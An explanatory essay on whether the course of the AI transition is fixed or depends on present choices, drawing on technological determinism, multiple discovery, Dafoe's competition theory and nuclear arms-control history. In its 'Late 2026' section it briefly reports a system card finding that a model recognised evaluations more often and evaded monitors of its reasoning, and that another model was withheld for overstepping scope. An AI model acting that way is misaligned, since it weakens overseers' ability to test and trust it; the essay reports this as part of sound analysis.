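# Does the course of the AI transition depend on choices made now? Leadership, planning and the record of earlier technologies

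## What does it mean to say that the AI transition depends on choices?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting human work to doing most of it, together with the political and economic changes that follow. People who build, study and govern AI disagree about how much of the transition anyone can still decide. Some think physics and competition have already determined nearly everything important about it. Others think governments, companies and communities are deciding those things now through what they permit and fund.

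Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state the deterministic view plainly in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the course of civilisation. All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends, before joining Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate corporate work, according to Fortune. Their essay ends with a recruiting notice, so they have an interest in its conclusion, but that is no reason to think it false.

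Anthony Aguirre writes in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that what follows the arrival of human-level AI depends on the nature of the technology, its developers' choices and the state of the world around them. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a futures-research body, argues in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that good management could bring great advances in medicine and education, and that the time to shape the outcome is now, before general AI exists. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He reasons that regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others.

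These positions overlap more than they seem to. Glenn says humanity will inevitably lose control of AI if nobody regulates it. Aguirre sees only four possible endings to a race between AI developers, and he expects catastrophic conflict or victory for the machines unless governments intervene. Barnett and his co-authors concede that a society may delay or regulate a technology. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when choices can change the outcome, and how many of those opportunities remain.

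### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that AI can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Glenn's Club of Rome article adds that AGI could repeatedly edit its own code to become more intelligent. A system might meet Fisher and Severini's definition well before it met Glenn's, so the definition affects when the question of whether anyone will build AGI is settled.

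Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by believing that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, but that tax law and ownership will determine who lives well afterwards.

An outcome is contingent if it would have been different had some earlier choice or accident been different. If a fire in a chip factory delays a model by a year, the model's release date is contingent, but nobody chose it. A choice can also push events in a direction the chooser could not have foreseen. So anyone who tells a legislator that the AI transition depends on choices is claiming not only that it is contingent, but also that the legislator has a real option and can tell roughly which way it will push events.

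In organisational research, ethical leadership means showing and promoting proper conduct through one's own acts, communication and decisions. More broadly, it means using power with regard for everyone affected. Proactive planning means preparing rules, institutions or safeguards before the harm or disruption they address has occurred. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He recalls that safety advocates, unsure what AI's effects would look like, mostly backed measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection on jobs. Such planning does not require control over whether AGI arrives, so a government that regards AGI as certain still has reason to prepare its unemployment insurance.

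### Six features that may differ in how open they are

"How the transition unfolds" covers at least six questions: whether anyone builds AGI, when, whether safeguards come before or after it, what form it takes, who controls it, and who gains. A person can believe that the answers to some of these are fixed and that others depend on choices. The later sections cover each question in turn.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is therefore close to Mechanize on whether AI will be developed, but far from it on whether choices can shape how that happens. Others do not concede that development must continue. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to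 permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill targets AI that exceeds human capabilities, which most definitions place a step beyond AGI, so someone could support the ban and still expect AGI.

Barnett and colleagues deny only that a society can forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, so on their view choices could still affect when it arrives. How much a delay would matter depends on what people would do with it. Keep The Future Human argues that humanity might adapt to the deeper disruptions, such as companies replacing workers wholesale, but only with much more time than the present pace allows. Choices could also affect the order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive. Five years of unused delay would not change that order, but a crash programme on safeguards could, even if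 the date of AGI stayed the same.

Form covers, among other things, whether developers build agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do them. The Mechanize founders think this is a false choice because agents will outcompete tools. Form also covers whether developers release powerful models openly, for anyone to use as they like. An open release is harder to reverse than most product decisions.

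Keep The Future Human describes control as currently lying with a handful of large private companies that are racing one another under little outside oversight. Aguirre thinks humans may lose control gradually. A chief executive whose competitors rely on AI advice can hardly refuse it, and may end up approving decisions she no longer understands. Who gains is a separate question, because one company could in principle own AGI and spread the proceeds widely, while a hundred could own it and leave most people poorer. Mechanize's founders expect vast abundance and longer lives for billions, but their argument that full automation is inevitable doesn't establish who would receive the income from it.

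### What would show that a choice mattered

Suppose somebody says that OpenAI's caution made a difference in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

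One way to find out is to construct a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead. The writer would have to judge whether the model would have done damage, and whether a rival would have released something comparable within weeks anyway. The weakness of counterfactuals is that these judgments can depend on the writer's general theory of how history works, which may be the very thing in dispute.

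Comparing similar cases requires less imagination. In this case, the investigator would look for another frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) that released a model about as capable and as difficult to control. But companies that hold models back probably differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how closely they watch for trouble, and there are very few frontier developers to compare.

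A natural experiment avoids that problem because chance, or an event with no other connection to the outcome, determines which cases are affected. For example, a leader dies in an accident, or a border drawn for unrelated reasons separates two similar towns. Among AI companies, an example would be a power failure that halted one firm's training run but not its rival's. Such events are rare and often provide evidence only on narrow questions.

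Determinists face the same tests. To show that choices do not matter, they need cases in which people chose differently and got much the same result. Whether a choice mattered also depends on which outcome one measures. OpenAI's decision clearly changed what its customers could use in October 2026, but it may have changed nothing about AI in 2030. A choice of that size has large consequences only under path dependence, where early events have a lasting influence on which of several possible outcomes comes about.

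Nobody can yet observe how the AI transition ends, so most of the evidence has to come from earlier technologies. How useful that evidence is depends on how similar AI is to those technologies, and people disagree a great deal about that.

### Disputes about AI as disputes about history

Fisher and Severini conclude that prominent debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, more than about the machines. They ask whether AGI will transform society at all, which they treat as prior to whether the effect will be good or bad. That question is also distinct from whether anyone can steer the change. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is certain, and weak ones that it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect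 slower change, whereas strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts mean much.

The camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence outside biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead technology can reasonably be forecast, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. On the third, the paper compares the growth of bottlenecks (B) with the growth of innovations that overcome them (I). If B > I, progress stagnates. If B = I, it continues at a steady rate. If B < I, each innovation makes later ones easier and growth compounds, which is what believers in an "intelligence explosion" expect.

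The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological growth will level off, and the data alone do little to settle the question. Both accept that an individual technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off. Kurzweil believes that successive S-curves add up to endless exponential growth, while Modis thinks that their combined growth is itself the middle of a larger S-curve. In 2005 Modis used his method to fit an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and rising.

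The paper, a close reading of selected authors, dates from January 2025. Twenty months later a leading developer was announcing the arrival of AGI, so a sceptical case can no longer rest on what the systems of 2024 could not do. The finding about history holds up better, because no test of a current model can show what several decades of change will look like. Fisher and Severini also write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to be first. Belief in determinism would then help cause the predicted result. They take this mechanism from the writer Vernor Vinge and argue for it without measuring it.

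In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett finds such a belief in the companies' own public writing. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and he reduces decades of contested research and investment to the phrase "deep learning worked", which mentions no researcher, investor or firm. Amodei describes liberal democracy as the place where humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and AI as a quicker way there. In Barkett's reading, both men present commercial decisions as the next stage of history, which makes alternatives look outdated without anyone having to argue against them.

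Two essays make a small sample, and Barkett has no evidence about how readers interpreted them. Some of the wording also counts against his reading. Altman's path to the Intelligence Age depends on "compute, energy, and human will", and human will is not obviously a force of nature. By November 2026 Amodei was insisting that people can change the size of the risks, though he was still convinced, as in his earlier essay, that AI itself is coming.

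Companies are not the only ones who talk this way. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one text from each of three rival groups: people who fear human extinction, people who want AI development to go faster, and critics of the harms AI already does. They conclude that each group treats the technology's path as predetermined and so narrows the policies that look possible. The texts they quote only partly support this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their example of the first group, wants international coordination to halt or strictly regulate AI, which would be pointless if the path were fixed. The Distributed AI Research Institute, their example of the critics, regards AI as something people can reshape or refuse. Each group seems instead to treat some features of the transition as given and another as open to choice.

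### Late 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and said, as Franzen reported, that it likely marks the onset of AGI. Ten weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next version. In passages reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, which Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at that level. OpenAI also reports that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after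 cutting off their internet access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration in AI to roughly the summer of 2026. Most of this comes from companies that were courting investors at the time and had reason to make their progress sound important, although the "High" rating also obliges OpenAI to monitor its own product more closely, which makes it less likely to be mere advertising. Amodei wrote in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the pace is anything like what these companies describe, ordinary lawmaking is too slow for it.

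## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

One reason to doubt that lawmakers can steer AI is lack of time. Barnett and colleagues argue more radically that a parliament could not steer it even with a century to do so. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where people can build barriers that delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the valley floor. Their argument has four steps.

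1. Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly. Often several people who know nothing of one another make the same thing at about the same time.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
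4. People therefore discover the path of technology and do not choose it. Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone decides now.

The evidence supports some parts of the last step much better than others.

### What has to come first

The first premise is the safest. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a project to put every major technology on a timeline and draw the links between them. The timeline so far has more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links. It forms a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by arrows where following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

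A graph of this kind fixes the order of two inventions only if a chain of arrows runs from one to the other. Ten inventions that do not depend on one another could arrive in more than three million different orders. The map in Asterisk has only about 1.1 arrows per technology, so it allows many possible orders, although its maker says many links are still missing. Some of the arrows also show that one invention inspired another, not that the later one required it. Samuel Colt's revolver gave the astronomer Pierre Janssen the idea for a rotating camera in 1874, and Janssen's device led, through another inventor, to Thomas Edison's movie camera. People could probably have invented cinema without the handgun.

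Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more practical example in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. He said people could have had seat belts ready when cars arrived, because nothing about the seat belt required a car. Drago's *Technocalvinism* similarly argues that, in principle, tools for defending a computer network need not come after tools for attacking it.

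Dafoe doubts that people can exploit this freedom easily. Someone would have to identify two workable paths that others were not already following, and then predict where each would lead. Anyone who can reliably spot the next workable technology can make a fortune from it, so such knowledge is scarce. The long-run effects of a technology are even harder to foresee. The order of inventions is more open than Barnett and colleagues allow, but it would be hard to change deliberately.

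The hourglass, also on the map, fits poorly with the claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and Egyptians had used water clocks, which work on a similar principle, long before that. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Perhaps few people felt the need for an hourglass, whereas many were trying to build better language models by 2020.

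### Inventions made more than once

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same method of smelting aluminium with electricity in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought such cases were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

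Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, collected the evidence for this view in *What Technology Wants* (2010). In one survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% believed that somebody had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16% said it had happened three times or more. A study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions found that in 45% of cases both sides had a working model within six months of each other. The patent study covered only inventions that people were already racing to make, so it cannot show how common such races are. Each scientist in the survey may have published dozens of results, so the share of results that others reached first could be much smaller than the share of scientists who were ever beaten. But Merton pointed out that lists of multiple discoveries leave out many near misses, since researchers often drop a project when they hear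 that someone else has finished it.

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of discoveries made independently by more than one person into 1,546 cases, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. Kelly reports that the counts fitted a Poisson distribution, which arises when many people each have a small, independent chance of making the same discovery. If the average number of discoverers is m, the share of possible discoveries with exactly k discoverers is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!.

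Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable, and it may be. But the same formula implies that people miss things. If m is 1, about 37% of possible discoveries have one finder, 26% have two or more, and 37% have none in the period in question. The share with no finder falls to 1% only when m reaches about 4.6, and by then about 94% of discoveries have more than one finder. Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even if many inventions are made later than they could have been, as the hourglass apparently was.

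The model wrongly assumes that all targets attract equal effort. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 sets of simultaneous discoveries, and Simonton found that the most prominent scientists generally took part in the most. Kelly's explanation is that they worked on important problems, where competition was strongest. Few problems have attracted as many well-funded researchers as AI does now. If a method for building AGI is within reach, it is very unlikely that all of them will miss it, and any one company's withdrawal would barely change that. Multiple discovery is therefore strong evidence that somebody will build a technology, at least where the prize is large and nobody stops the search.

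Simultaneous discoveries show that a step was close at hand given what people already knew, but not that people had to know those things in that century. Hall and Héroult did not know each other, but they had inherited the same chemistry. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Merton claimed only that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated. Another scholar Kelly cites, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, warned against concluding from such patterns that printing was bound to appear in Germany around 1450. Printers in China had been using movable type for some four centuries by then.

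Albert Einstein is a useful test of how far choices can move the date of a discovery, because people so often call him irreplaceable. His biographer Walter Isaacson thinks somebody else would have found relativity without him, but at least ten years later. That delay is short in the history of physics, but it would be a long time in AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design on which modern language models depend, only in 2017.

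Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that some of the central ideas behind neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If nobody had thought of them by then, cheap computing would soon have let any doctoral student stumble on them. The cost of computing therefore sets the start and end of a window in which a breakthrough is likely. Drago believes that people opened this window for AI much earlier than they had to. Google published the transformer when secrecy would have been more profitable, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect a hit. Drago concludes that we are decades closer to general intelligence as a result, and points out that experts have sharply shortened their forecasts since 2020. The shorter forecasts show that progress surprised the experts, but not that those three decisions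 caused it. Still, such decisions also partly determine how much computing power is available, since Nvidia's revenue depends on what its customers choose to buy. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the window was.

Multiple discovery is much weaker evidence about what form an invention takes and who ends up with it. Kelly concedes most of this in *What Technology Wants*. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, who used different filaments, wires and voltages. Kelly thinks the electric bulb was inevitable but no particular design was. The inventor Danny Hillis guessed, when speaking to Kelly, that perhaps ten thousand people think of a possibility, a thousand see how it might work, about ten get a device running, and one persuades the world to use it. If he is even roughly right, an invention becomes less inevitable as it moves from an idea to the stage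 where somebody gains power or money from it.

The clearest case is from the Second World War, when six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, all working in secret, found the same formula for the conditions under which a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Four teams treated it only as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them made a bomb. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1938 that physicists would find the formula, but that prediction would not have shown which country would have nuclear weapons in 1945.

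### Societies that never met

The inventors of 1886 shared a scientific inheritance, so Barnett and colleagues also need cases of people who did not. They compare Spain with the Aztecs, whose ancestors had lived apart from Europeans for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. Both societies had irrigation, rectangular street plans, a concept of zero, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. But Spain also had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and Cortés and his local allies took the Aztec capital within about two years. Despite how much the two societies had converged, their remaining differences helped decide which ruled the other.

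Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* gives more systematic evidence. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.93 for those three regions and 0.85 with the Americas added. These are impressive results for such patchy records, and they are the best evidence for a common order.

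However, the method favours agreement between regions. An innovation was listed only if three regions had it, so inventions peculiar to one region could not lower the score. Even so, only 22 of the 53 turned up in the Americas. Two sequences that run from stone tools to farming can also correlate very closely even if neighbouring items swap places. Arguments about order in AI are mostly about developments close together in time, and the prehistoric record offers no evidence about gaps that small. An example is whether a reliable way of monitoring AI agents arrives two years before the agents that need it or two years after.

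Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago rejects this because people can push carts, and because the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The Inca example is weaker than he thinks, since many Inca roads climbed mountains by stone steps, where a cart would be a hindrance. The Maya are a stronger example. They built broad, raised causeways, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles, but didn't use carts on them.

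A determinist may answer that Mexico uses wheels today. Drago objects that if the thesis allows unlimited time, no evidence could ever count against it. He also notes that Barnett and colleagues narrow the thesis during their essay, from technology in general to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. If people then pass over an invention for centuries, a defender can say that its advantage must not have been overwhelming. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, which is a sound criticism of the general thesis.

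The objection works less well against what they say about AI, because there they make predictions that could prove wrong. They say that agents able to replace workers outright will have an overwhelming advantage, and that any nation which rejects AI will quickly fall far behind. If a country rejected AI and prospered, they would be wrong. But they predict the complete replacement of human labour only in "the long run", so they could still defend that prediction however many decades passed without it happening.

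### How competition could make technology look autonomous

Carts reached Mexico with the Spanish conquest. This suggests that convergence may depend less on invention than on what happens to societies that fail to adopt their rivals' technology. Dafoe developed this idea into a theory in a 2015 paper, and the 80,000 Hours interview includes a plain restatement of it.

Dafoe was trying to defend technological determinism against its critics. As a doctoral student at Cornell, he wanted to explain long trends, such as the steady rise in the energy that civilisations use, and his department told him that this was technological determinism, which no serious scholar believed. Dafoe thinks the label covers several claims that people should judge separately. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford treated technology almost as an agent that drove society. Others make the more modest claim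 that people can build their politics into physical things, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another claim is that technological systems have momentum because sunk costs keep them going. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, for example, it became difficult to create a dense town centre for pedestrians. The political theorist Langdon Winner emphasised unintended consequences, which leave society drifting without a plan or a fixed course.

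These claims have different implications for choice. If technology runs itself, choices are futile. But boulevards affect politics only because somebody decided where to put them, and momentum makes early decisions about a system matter more than later ones. Someone who accepts the last two claims could be more anxious to influence AI now, before companies and governments have sunk their money into one way of using it.

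Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to follow from their scale of analysis. Those who study a workshop or a committee over a few years find people arguing, guessing and choosing, and conclude that society shapes technology. Those who study whole civilisations over centuries find regular trends and lean towards determinism. Both sorts of finding can be true at their own scale. Dafoe compares the scholars with scientists studying water. One group shows that wind makes ripples, another that thrown rocks make waves, and a third that the sea rises and falls with the moon. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because nobody could yet explain how the moon moves water.

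Dafoe proposes military-economic adaptationism as the missing explanation. It begins with groups that are free, locally, to live as they like and to use or ignore any invention. But every way of life needs resources that rivals also want. Eventually one group uses a new technology in a way that makes it richer or stronger, and its neighbours must either copy it or gradually lose trade, territory or independence. After enough rounds of this, the surviving societies are those whose arrangements suit the competition, whatever people originally hoped for. War is usually unnecessary because rulers see the danger and reform in advance. A historian reading these rulers' papers will find sincere talk of progress or national greatness and may miss the competitive pressure behind it.

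Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had proposed something close to Dafoe's theory as an interpretation of Marx, in which economic and military rivalry between societies is a driving force of history. Dafoe's theory also responds to a well-known metaphor. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recounts the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People choose twice on this view, first when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Dafoe agrees that technology opens the door, but says that "military–economic competition" is what "forces us through".

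His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the country largely turned away from firearms and the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his guns and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen and Japan was rapidly importing Western industry. Japan had been able to choose a different way of life, but only until a stronger power decided to end it. British electricity went through a milder version of this. According to the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long preferred small local power systems, which suited its ideas about democracy, until they became too expensive in wartime. In the interview Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had legislated for a national grid in 1926, after the First World War exposed the weaknesses of the local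 systems.

Both cases fit the theory, and both show that competitive pressure can take a long time to take effect. Japan delayed for two and a half centuries, which is a long time except on the scale of very long-run history. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that Japan could delay so long because it was an island and difficult to invade. The pressure should be strong when rivals are close and a technology gives its users a large and rapid advantage, and weak when any of these conditions is missing. AI companies can copy one another's methods within months, so they have much less freedom to delay than the shoguns did. The theory does not imply that competition selects for arrangements that people like. Dafoe says that the spread of farming probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

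### The bicycle

The bicycle was a favourite example of the scholars whom Dafoe was answering. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used it to argue for what they called the social construction of technology. As Asterisk notes, two-wheelers such as the draisine and the high-wheeled penny-farthing came decades before the modern "safety" bicycle of 1885. Pinch and Bijker argued that people at the time did not agree on what problem the machine should solve, and that the earlier designs were therefore not just clumsy steps towards the right one.

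Pinch and Bijker identify the groups that cared about a device and ask what each took it to be. To athletic young men, the penny-farthing was fast and pleasantly dangerous. To older men, and to women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, it was a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. The disagreement ends in closure, when the groups settle on one design and the alternatives disappear. The air-filled tyre, for example, was introduced to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists thought it ugly and unnecessary. When riders who used it began winning races, the sporting cyclists came to see it as a way to go faster, which they had always cared about, and opposition collapsed.

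This is good evidence that people can disagree for years about what a technology is for, and that the outcome depends partly on whose complaints count. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe than it first appears. The air tyre won over its critics by proving faster in races, and versions of the 1885 design have since spread to nearly every country. Fashion, skirts and bravado mattered in the short run, but over a century an efficient machine displaced less efficient ones. The constructivist account better explains the years before that design took over, when women and cautious riders might have waited much longer for a bicycle they could use if makers had listened only to racers.

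Constructivists also object to technological determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) describes its antidemocratic slant as well recognised among scholars. If citizens believe that a technology is unavoidable, they have no reason to vote on it. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history also need to know where change will be difficult, or they will waste their effort. Both points are right, but they don't help settle whether determinism is true.

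### Shocks and coordination

A theory of slow selection doesn't easily explain rare events that change a great deal at once. The effects of most decisions fade, but a few decisions have large and lasting effects. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer may have prevented a nuclear war by refusing to believe a false warning of American missiles. One such event might be an exception. But if they recur every few decades, and each changes what later inventors and rulers have to work with, their effects could add up and histories that began alike would diverge.

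Determinists can reply that big trends absorb even enormous shocks. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the economies of Germany and Japan rebounded from the devastation of the Second World War in less than a decade and returned to their earlier growth paths. This is a fair point about economic output, but political power moved to quite different people. Both countries were under authoritarian rule when the war began, and West Germany and Japan recovered as democracies with new constitutions. Their recovery is also weak evidence about what would follow a catastrophe that, unlike the war, devastated most of the world.

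The other gap in the theory concerns coordination. Competition forces a group to adopt a technology only if the group and its rivals cannot agree to do without it. Unlike the moon's pull on the tides, rivalry between states consists of what people do, so it can weaken if they behave differently. Humans once lived in small bands and now maintain states, alliances and treaties covering most of the planet. A civilisation that continued to get better at acting together might one day choose among technologies deliberately. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era and that culture has become more global, though he thinks competitive pressure remains. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect. He criticises some well-known scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only the feedback that makes things worse and leaving out the people who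 would organise against it.

These are reasons to think that the determinist mechanism can weaken, but they do not establish that it will weaken soon enough to affect AI. Coordination has improved over centuries, with long reversals, while the leading AI companies are talking about a timescale of years. Most earlier attempts to restrain a technology were also easier in one respect, because fewer parties expected to gain so much by winning.

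### Accepting determinism and worrying anyway

Keller, who replied to Barnett and colleagues in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a determinist and is alarmed about AI for that reason. He believes that how a society produces things explains much of how it treats its members. Rice needs shared irrigation and wheat suits family farms, so the two crops encourage different habits of cooperation. Plough farming rewards physical strength, while hoe farming lets women do more of the valuable work, and Keller thinks hoe cultures became less patriarchal as a result. Governments that live on oil or minerals tend to put those resources ahead of the public.

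He then applies the same reasoning to full automation. If a government no longer depended on its citizens for valuable work, it would lose one of its main reasons to treat them well. Citizens would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers, or on whatever power people retain when nobody needs their labour. Keller thinks neither is reliable. He may be too pessimistic, since armies, elections and moral conviction have also restrained governments, and the effect of oil on politics varies widely from country to country. But his objection identifies a gap in the original essay. Barnett and colleagues use technology to explain why societies end up with kings and bureaucracies, yet they promise that automation will bring abundance for everyone without asking what kind of government it would tend to produce.

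Keller also argues that the route can matter even when the destination is fixed. In his view, Britain was bound to lose its empire because it had become too expensive for a small country to run. But its colonies left in different ways. The United States fought its way out early, while Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully. In India, independence and partition displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. These countries differed in so many other ways that the comparison cannot establish how much the way they left affected their later fortunes. It does show that a prediction can be correct about the outcome and omit how it will come about. A forecast in 1900 that India would eventually govern itself would have been right, but it would not have helped a family in Punjab decide whether to flee in the summer of 1947.

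## Have societies held back or redirected powerful technologies before?

Barnett and colleagues make one claim about control that we can test directly against history. They accept that governments can restrain a technology that has a good substitute. They argue that the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because people could burn coal or gas instead. But they say that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and has no good substitute.

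A technology that met those conditions, but that people went without anyway, would count against them. Such cases are rare. But governments can also control a technology without preventing it. They can limit how many countries have it, require safeguards first, or fund a competing technology until it is good enough to take over. How often these measures have worked is relevant to decisions about AI, even if outright prevention has never worked.

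### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because no conventional weapon comes close to them. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. Part of the plan was for the agency to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but no such fuel is possible.

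Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress trusted him, took a tougher version to the UN that June. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants' report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. Baruch demanded punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs within three months and that everyone discuss controls afterwards. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of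 December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the two powers had more than 10,000 warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American officials had little fear of an arms race because they expected to stay ahead for years. Goodwill alone could not have solved the problem of monitoring, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have seen things that Moscow considered vital to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan, though they think something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 might have.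 The episode is good evidence for the determinists, and for Dafoe's view that military competition leaves rivals little choice, although it is only one case and historians know much less about the Soviet side.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than President Kennedy feared. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes his fear in March 1963 that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and perhaps as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s. By the end of 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a single device. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

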